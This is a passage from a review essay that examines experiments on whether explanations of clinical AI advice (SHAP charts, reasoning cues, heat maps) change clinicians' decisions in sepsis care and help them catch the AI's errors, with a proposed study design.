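On a 7-point scale, clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful with the SHAP chart than with text alone (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.43). They also rated the AI's effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher (0.51 to 1.66). However, their confidence in the treatment they chose didn't differ significantly between displays. They chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with each version of the AI, compared with 33% when they saw no AI.

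Clinicians made only 24 decisions with each display, so 42% is ten decisions and 33% is eight. The 95% confidence interval for ten out of 24 runs from about 25% to 61%. The SHAP chart could have raised or lowered agreement considerably without the study detecting it, and Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to determine whether it did.

The fixed order is another weakness. The team chose it so that participants could get used to the interface gradually, but it meant that everyone had some practice before seeing the SHAP chart on their third patient. Familiarity could explain part of the rise in perceived usefulness. The order could also have hidden an effect on agreement. By the third patient, clinicians had already received one piece of unusual advice, and any loss of trust might have cancelled out any gain from the chart. Patients appeared in random order,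 so differences between patients are a less likely explanation.

### Ignoring, negotiating, considering and trusting

The recordings showed much more variety than the agreement rate. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the 24 clinicians into four patterns:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted parts of it, such as the fluid but not the vasopressor, or changed the dose or timing |
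| Consider | 3 | Accepted all of it or none, mostly depending on how certain they felt |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least part of it every time |

A simple agreement rate doesn't capture most of what the negotiators did. One doctor didn't object to a recommended vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours for a response. This would count as disagreement, although the doctor might have given the vasopressor later.

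The AI also seems to have moved clinicians away from their usual practice, but mostly not toward its own recommendations. The share of decisions that matched what most of the senior doctors in the study chose unaided was 63% without the AI and 50% with it. Of the 36 decisions made with the AI that differed from the majority choice, only six fully matched the AI's recommendation.

Some clinicians used the SHAP chart as a reason to reject the AI's advice. One went against it because they couldn't see why a low blood urea nitrogen should favour fluids over vasopressors. If a chart persuades one doctor to follow the advice and another to reject it, both decisions change but the average agreement stays the same, so an unchanged average can't establish that the chart had no influence.

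The SHAP chart couldn't have answered this clinician's question, because it showed only why the patient belonged to a particular state, not why patients in that state should get fluids. The team computed the SHAP values on a separate XGBoost model trained to predict whether a patient was in that state. The chart of alternative treatments was more relevant to the decision, and one clinician switched from vasopressors to fluids after seeing that few past clinicians had restarted vasopressors.

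Clinicians who negotiated rated the recommendations 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness on average, while the others rated them 2.8. The researchers grouped the clinicians by what they said while thinking aloud, and someone who talks about using the advice will probably also rate it as useful. The difference in ratings therefore may not contradict Nagendran's finding that ratings don't track behaviour, although it seems to.

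Eleven of the 24 said they would next examine the patient, for example by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. They considered the results more reliable than anything available to the AI. Explanations based on the hospital record cannot replace these results, which may limit how much they influence fluid decisions.

### Intelligent reasoning cues

Because so many clinicians had used only parts of the advice, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, stopped treating the AI's output as something to accept or reject. They instead treat a display as a collection of separate pieces of information, which they call intelligent reasoning cues. Each cue can affect a different stage of a clinician's thinking. They built eight:

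| Type | Cues |
|---|---|
| Description of the case | Features the patient shares with similar patients; features that are unusual |
| Risk | The risk of an outcome; whether that risk differs with the treatment |
| Other clinicians' actions | How common a treatment was; whether one treatment clearly predominated |
| Treatment plan | The mention of a plan; a recommendation of one plan as best |

A list of important features is only one of these eight cues. All eight use the same neural network, which finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and summarises their features, treatments and outcomes.

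The researchers observed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds. They then asked 25 fellows (doctors training in a specialty) to think aloud about four complex sepsis cases, three with some of the AI cues and one without AI. The clearest example of influence was the case of a patient they called Richard. Every AI display for this case mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 fellows who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six fellows without AI considered them. With so few fellows, the difference could be due to chance (exact test, p-value about 0.07).

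Sivaraman and colleagues report that mentioning a plan could lead a clinician to consider it, whatever else the AI showed about that plan. This fits Nagendran's experiment, where the suggested dose had a measurable effect but the reasons for it did not. Something similar may happen with risk alerts. A sepsis alert that lists lactate could remind a nurse to ask for another lactate test even if lactate had little to do with the score, so an incorrect explanation could still change the nurse's decision.

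### One recommendation or several options

The largest of these experiments tested the format of the AI's advice, not its explanation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 228 US critical-care physicians to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician treated four to six complex patients on screen, one of them without AI, and chose from a list of 14 to 16 treatments for each patient. Five sepsis experts who had not seen the AI's advice had rated every treatment from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The researchers called a choice optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

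The advice came from the same network as the reasoning cues. The network compares death rates among similar past patients who received each of 12 treatments, and recommends the treatment with the lowest rate. Doctors tend to give more treatment to sicker patients, so light treatment can look safer than it is. The published example of the display shows a recommendation to stop fluids and wean the patient off all vasopressors.

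In past records, the model's recommendations looked better overall than the treatments doctors had chosen, but this advantage disappeared for several kinds of complex patient. The experiment used only complex cases, where the advice was often poor:

| Format | Optimal choices | Expected if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
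| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors shown a single recommendation made optimal choices significantly more often than those shown which options to avoid (56.3% against 42.9%, adjusted odds ratio 2.08). This surprised the team, who had expected the less direct formats to protect doctors' independent judgement. None of the three formats differed significantly from having no AI, though the single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077).

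The evidence for a difference between formats is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers preregistered a main analysis of the full ratings from 1 to 7, but later replaced it with the share of optimal choices, which is easier to interpret. In the preregistered analysis, the single recommendation still did better than the options to avoid, but the odds ratio was smaller, at 1.46, and the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

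Doctors who saw a recommended treatment did far better than if they had always followed it. They sometimes copied it, matching the recommendation in 26.8% of their choices, compared with 8.0% for unaided doctors. Often they chose a neighbouring treatment instead, such as the same fluids with a different vasopressor plan. When the advice was poor, 38.8% of their choices were neighbours of the recommended treatment, compared with 25.5% for unaided doctors, a difference that could be due to chance. When the advice was good, the share was 21.3%, compared with 48.7% for unaided doctors.

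Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation". They think a surprising recommendation made doctors reassess the patient and then move part of the way towards the advice. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about a case, and five of these had seen the single recommendation. However, moving one step from a poor recommendation helps only if a good treatment is next to it. This was often true in the experiment, but the experiment included only six patients, so it may not be true for others.

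None of the physicians saw a SHAP chart or a list of features, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have helped. In written comments, 23 participants asked for a causal explanation of the advice. But giving physicians more information, in the form of a list of options instead of a single recommendation, did not improve their decisions. Some participants were frustrated when the AI offered opposing treatments with similar confidence.

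### Contrasting results from outside sepsis

Two studies from surgical care are more encouraging. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017; published in a journal in 2018) describes Prescience, a system that predicts low blood oxygen (hypoxaemia) during an operation and shows which factors raise or lower the risk. The developers trained Prescience on the records of about 50,000 operations. According to the University of Washington, they added explanations after anaesthetists told them that a prediction alone was not enough.

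Anaesthetists predicted hypoxaemia better with Prescience than without it. The researchers estimated that doctors who now anticipate 15% of episodes could anticipate 30% with Prescience. But they only compared the complete system with no system, so the improvement might have come entirely from the risk score rather than the explanations. In this respect the study resembles Nagendran's comparison of AI advice with the baseline, which also found an effect.

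In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, Hur and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. They asked 63 surgeons and physicians to decide on blood transfusions for surgical patients before and after seeing a model's advice. The average weight of advice, meaning how far doctors moved from their first decision towards the model's as a fraction of the gap, was 0.50 for the advice alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart, and 0.73 with a SHAP chart and an explanation in clinical terms. At these averages, a doctor who had planned two units of blood and was advised to order four would move to 3.0, 3.2 and 3.5 units respectively.

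A third experiment outside sepsis found no such increase. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, 32 physicians each estimated the probability of survival for 59 patients, before and after seeing a model's estimate. The median weight of advice was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one. With or without an explanation, the physicians didn't move towards the advice at all in at least a quarter of the evaluations. The researchers excluded 72 of the 1,888 evaluations because the physician's first and last answers both equalled the advice, which makes the weight of advice undefined.

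Explanations don't always improve clinicians' opinions of a model. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that adding an explanation made no significant difference to satisfaction, trust or understanding. Most participants had already responded positively to the model's output alone, which left less room for improvement.

### Why the results may differ

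Much of the difference between Hur's results and those in sepsis probably comes from what the explanations contained. Nagendran's display listed the features that made a patient typical of a group, and the SHAP chart in the 2023 sepsis study explained only how the system had grouped the patient. Neither connected a measurement to the recommended treatment. A clinical explanation can do so, for example by citing a patient's low blood count before an operation in which heavy bleeding is likely.

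Like explanations written by language models, a clinical explanation can also include medical arguments that had no effect on the model's prediction. The higher weight of advice would then measure how persuasive the text was, whether or not it was faithful to the model.

The decisions differ too. Doctors disagree widely about fluids in sepsis, and several clinicians in the 2023 study judged the AI against their own habits or treatment guidelines. The AI Clinician sometimes recommended doses that they found absurdly small, such as 75 ml over four hours, because its dose levels came from dividing past doses into equal-sized groups. One clinician compared this to "sprinkling water on her". A good explanation is unlikely to persuade doctors to follow advice that looks so odd. Transfusion advice may have seemed more reasonable from the start, making doctors more willing to consider the reasons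 for it.

The method of measurement could also contribute. Hur's team recorded each doctor's decision before and after the advice, so they could detect smaller effects than Nagendran's comparison, where differences between doctors make effects harder to see. But asking people the same question again after showing them new information may encourage them to change their answer, and a longer explanation may make them feel they are expected to. The triage experiment used the same before-and-after method and found no increase, so the method can't be the whole reason.

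The triage experiment is probably the closest comparison to a sepsis or AKI alert, because the physicians were estimating a probability under time pressure, not choosing a dose. But the exercise required them to consider every prediction, while TREWS users had little time to look at explanations in practice.

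## Catching errors: do explanations help when the AI is wrong

Developers and regulators often present explanations as a safety measure, because a clinician who sees the reasons for a recommendation can reject it if the reasons are bad. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, set out the argument in four steps:

1. The clinician receives an unsafe recommendation.
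2. The system shows an explanation of it.
3. The clinician notices a flaw in the explanation, or finds nothing in it that would justify such advice.
4. The clinician rejects the recommendation.

Clinicians can use an explanation to catch a model's error only if the explanation is faithful, since a flaw in an unfaithful explanation may not be a flaw in the model. The flaw also has to be visible to someone who knows medicine but not machine learning, and the clinician needs time to look for it. Clinicians must also still accept good recommendations.

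That last condition is easy to overlook. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently at three hospitals around Boston. Of the hospital stays it flagged, 14.5% involved sepsis. A nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right about 86% of the time and caught every false alert, but would also have dismissed every patient the model had correctly identified. A fair test therefore has to count both kinds of rejection:

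Benefit of an explanation = rise in rejections of wrong advice − rise in rejections of right advice

If explanations lead staff to reject 70% of false alerts instead of 60%, and 30% of true alerts instead of 20%, they have made staff more sceptical but no better at telling true alerts from false ones.

### Automation bias

The main threat to the safety argument is automation bias, or uncritical reliance on automated advice. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. *Deciding with the machine* gives an example of omission in sepsis care, where an inexperienced nurse delays reporting a patient's decline because the system hasn't flagged anything. The paper also describes the opposite problem, a nurse who dismisses alerts by reflex after seeing so many false ones.

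The bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

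Explanations could weaken this bias by making people stop and think, but they could also strengthen it. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference. The participants may have taken any explanation as a sign that the advice was good.

### Dangerous advice on a simulated ward

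Researchers at Imperial College London tested how intensive-care doctors respond to dangerous advice about sepsis. They published the experiment in two articles, the eye-tracking paper and Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Each of the 38 doctors treated six simulated patients in a room with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a member of the team playing the nurse.

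For each patient, the doctor prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour, saw the AI's recommended doses on a large screen, and could then change the prescription. The doctor also said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's doses automatically. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme under- or overdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to raise the vasopressor dramatically in a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

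The researchers invented the advice, so there was no real model behind it. Next to the doses, the screen always showed four explanations of kinds that developers use for systems like the AI Clinician:

- how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives;
- how the dose would change the predicted risk of death;
- the five most important features;
- the three past patients who had most influenced the recommendation.

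| | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 152 | 76 |
| Doctor would stop the AI's doses | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wanted senior help or a second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose (ml/h) | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Looks at the AI screen (19 doctors) | 704 | 962 |
| Looks at the explanations (19 doctors) | 75 | 94 |

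The doctors clearly distinguished dangerous advice from safe advice, but they failed to stop the dangerous dose in about 13 of the 76 unsafe trials. They either stopped it or asked for senior help in 92% of the unsafe trials, and did neither in about six.

The abstract of the 2025 article compares this 92% with the 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes requests for help. Including them would raise the figure for safe advice to at least 36%. Many of the requests also had nothing to do with the AI, since doctors wanted help in 40% of trials before seeing its advice.

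Unsafe advice may have influenced doctors more than the 83% suggests. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in the weight of advice between safe and unsafe recommendations. The average vasopressor dose changed much more after unsafe advice, partly because that advice was far from what the doctors had planned. These averages include doctors who accepted the advice, so they don't show whether doctors who stopped the advice also moved towards it.

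In half of the unsafe trials, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted advice they had first wanted to stop. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, but a colleague who is confident in the AI could evidently persuade a doctor to reverse a correct rejection of its advice.

### What the doctors' eye movements can and can't show

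Festor and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to find out whether the explanations had helped. If doctors reject bad advice because they see flaws in its explanation, they might be expected to study the explanation more closely when the advice is bad. The glasses worked properly for only 19 of the 38 doctors. The team saw no evidence that this biased the sample, but 32% of the 19 were senior, compared with 55% of the whole group.

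Doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, almost entirely because they looked more at the recommended doses. They didn't look significantly more at the explanations, or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to investigate. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not clearly "rescue" the doctors, which calls into question the explanations' value as protection against bad advice.

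That doubt is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence against explanations. Doctors looked at the explanations 25% more often when the advice was unsafe, but the team acknowledges that the sample was too small to tell whether this difference was real. Looking is also a poor measure of use. A doctor might spot a flaw at a glance, or study a chart for a long time because it is confusing.

A more basic problem is that every doctor saw explanations in every trial, so we can't tell whether they would have stopped more or less than 83% of the unsafe advice if they had seen only the doses. Each patient's explanations were also the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A doctor could still have noticed that the reasons didn't fit an extreme dose, but the explanations gave no sign of what had gone wrong in the imaginary model.

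The errors were also unusually easy to catch. In a pilot, 93% of doctors' ratings of whether a recommendation was safe matched the team's. The doctors were under no time pressure and had examined the patient and chosen their own doses before seeing the advice, so they could recognise an absurd dose without an explanation. Both articles note that doctors might be worse at rejecting less extreme errors. An explanation would be most useful for those errors.

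Even so, the doctors liked the explanations, rating their usefulness 3.2 out of 4 on average. These ratings didn't correlate with how often the doctors looked at each explanation. Ratings predicted behaviour just as poorly in the same team's 2023 prescription experiment.

### Heat maps and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in 2023, had the comparison group that the Imperial experiment lacked. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read online case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

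All participants began with two cases without AI, followed by six with AI predictions. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the predictions for three of those six cases came from deliberately biased models. One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older. According to The Hospitalist, 226 participants saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

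The explanations were heat maps, a form of saliency map that colours the parts of a chest X-ray that mattered most to the model. For the biased models, they highlighted areas irrelevant to the disease. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, shows one that colours the bones, where low density reveals a patient's age, instead of the lungs.

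Participants were right 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 | +2.2 |

The heat maps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that participants lost to the biased models. Suman Pal, a hospital doctor who wasn't involved in the study, noted in The Hospitalist that this improvement wasn't significant. Most of the lost accuracy came from participants diagnosing conditions that patients didn't have. Jabbour said the team had tried to make the flaws obvious and had expected participants to notice them.

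This is much stronger evidence against the safety argument than the Imperial experiment, because the heat maps showed what was wrong with the models and clinicians still followed the predictions. But participants who saw heat maps did no worse with the biased models than those who didn't, so the study also doesn't support the fear that explanations make automation bias worse.

### From X-rays to hourly measurements

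The result might not hold for sepsis and AKI alerts. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model's prediction, but not what the model detected there. Hospital doctors who aren't radiologists may not realise that colour over the ribs means the model has detected old age. A SHAP chart would list "age: 82" at the top, which is far easier to question. Jabbour said that clinicians have to understand an explanation before they can use it to find a fault.

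In some ways, errors are harder to see in hourly measurements than in X-rays. Anyone can see when a highlighted area lies outside the lungs, but nearly every input to a sepsis model is medically related to sepsis. A few inputs would stand out as odd, such as the warming blanket that occlusion ranked first for Google's AKI model, but antibiotic orders would not.

Most false alerts don't involve a strange shortcut. Suppose a patient has a pulse of 110, a temperature of 38.1 °C and a high white cell count on the day after an operation. The model raises an alert, and its explanation lists those three measurements. The explanation can be faithful and medically sensible even if the patient doesn't have sepsis. The model could give the same list for a patient who does have early sepsis.

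A surgeon might still use the list to dismiss the alert, knowing that the first patient is in pain and that white cells often rise after surgery. The list would help by showing which measurements the surgeon can already account for. This is a more realistic hope for sepsis alerts than finding flaws in a model's reasoning, but neither experiment tested it. The same knowledge could also lead the surgeon to explain away signs of a real infection in the second patient.

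There appear to be no published experiments that show clinicians wrong sepsis or AKI alerts with and without explanations. The closest recent studies tested other kinds of AI advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, most doctors gave more doses of a drug to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was. By contrast, the 228 physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment often improved on poor treatment advice without any explanation of it.

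### Patients the model misses

When a model misses a patient with sepsis, it raises no alert, so clinicians usually have no explanation to examine. Tuttle and colleagues used the alert threshold that Epic recommends for initial testing. At the rates they found, about 33 of every 1,000 hospital stays would involve sepsis. The model would flag 20 of these in time and miss 13, and it would raise false alerts in about 120 other stays. Explanations could accompany the 140 alerts but would not help clinicians find the 13 missed patients.

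*MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as proof of safety "AI omission trust", and argues that it becomes more dangerous as clinicians trust a system more. Some reassurance is justified, because the risk of sepsis in the Boston data was 1.5% without an alert, compared with 3.3% overall. But if a nurse already puts a patient's chance of sepsis at 30%, the absence of an alert from a model with 62% sensitivity and 87.6% specificity should lower it only to about 16%, which is still far too high to ignore.

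An earlier experiment with prescribing software measured errors of omission directly. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that when the software failed to warn of a prescribing error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people working without such software. Most of these errors were serious enough to harm a patient.

One possible remedy is for a model to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, as COMPOSER does when a patient's data look too unfamiliar. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this idea with 259 clinicians and the same three lung and heart conditions as in the 2023 study. In place of a wrong prediction, some participants saw a message that the model was leaving the decision to them. These are the results for the conditions on which the AI was wrong or withheld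 its prediction:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments (share of patients without the condition) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments (share of patients with the condition) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the missed treatments. Clinicians seem to have read the message that a prediction had been withheld as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. The other predictions on the screen may also have drawn their attention away from the withheld one.

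Everyone treated the cases without AI first, so tiredness or the order of the cases could explain part of the difference. On a ward, a missing sepsis alert could have a larger effect than an explicit message, because it gives clinicians even less reason to think about sepsis, or a smaller one, because nothing prompts them to interpret the absence of an alert.

False alerts can also lead to missed patients. Many hospitals let staff mute an alert for some hours after they dismiss it. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after every alert, the model's AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance. They think this happened because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alert, and muting then hides a later, correct one. An explanation that helps a nurse dismiss a false alert could therefore contribute to a missed case hours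 later.

Explanations could help with patients the model misses only if clinicians could open one for any patient, including those without an alert. A display might then show that the predicted risk is low mainly because nobody has measured lactate, which would give a worried nurse a good reason to discount the prediction. DeepAKI's display could do something like this because it includes features that lower the risk, but the xAI-EWS display could not.

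### An experiment that would settle the question

Nagendran and colleagues sketch a better design with six conditions, in which safe and unsafe advice each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none. For sepsis alerts, researchers could adapt it as follows:

1. Collect true alerts, false alerts and missed cases from a model that hospitals actually use, and have specialists decide which patients had sepsis without seeing the model's output.
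2. Randomly assign clinicians to see the risk score alone, the score with an explanation that has passed tests of faithfulness, or the score with a plausible explanation taken from another patient.
3. Ask what they would do next, such as examine the patient, take a culture, start antibiotics or dismiss the alert.
4. Calculate the benefit of each explanation, counting rejections of both false and true alerts, and compare how often each group overlooks the missed cases.

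The borrowed explanation is essential because, if it changed decisions as much as the faithful one, that would suggest clinicians were responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The false alerts also have to be ordinary mistakes made by the model, because testing with extreme errors would show only that doctors can recognise an absurd recommendation.

Such a study would be large but feasible. Suppose clinicians reject 60% of false alerts and 20% of true ones without an explanation, and a useful explanation raises the first figure to 70% without changing the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting this benefit, each of the three groups would need about 600 decisions on false alerts and 600 on true ones. The total is about 3,600 decisions, or 300 clinicians judging 12 alerts each. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same clinician tend to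 be similar and the study would also need cases the AI missed. Jabbour's team recruited 457 clinicians for its 2023 study.

Half of the alerts in this design are true, compared with about one in seven in the Boston hospitals. Clinicians who have learned to dismiss alerts by reflex may never read the explanation, so a positive result would still need to be confirmed on real wards. AKI would need its own experiment, because staff respond differently to its alerts and a wrong response does different harm.
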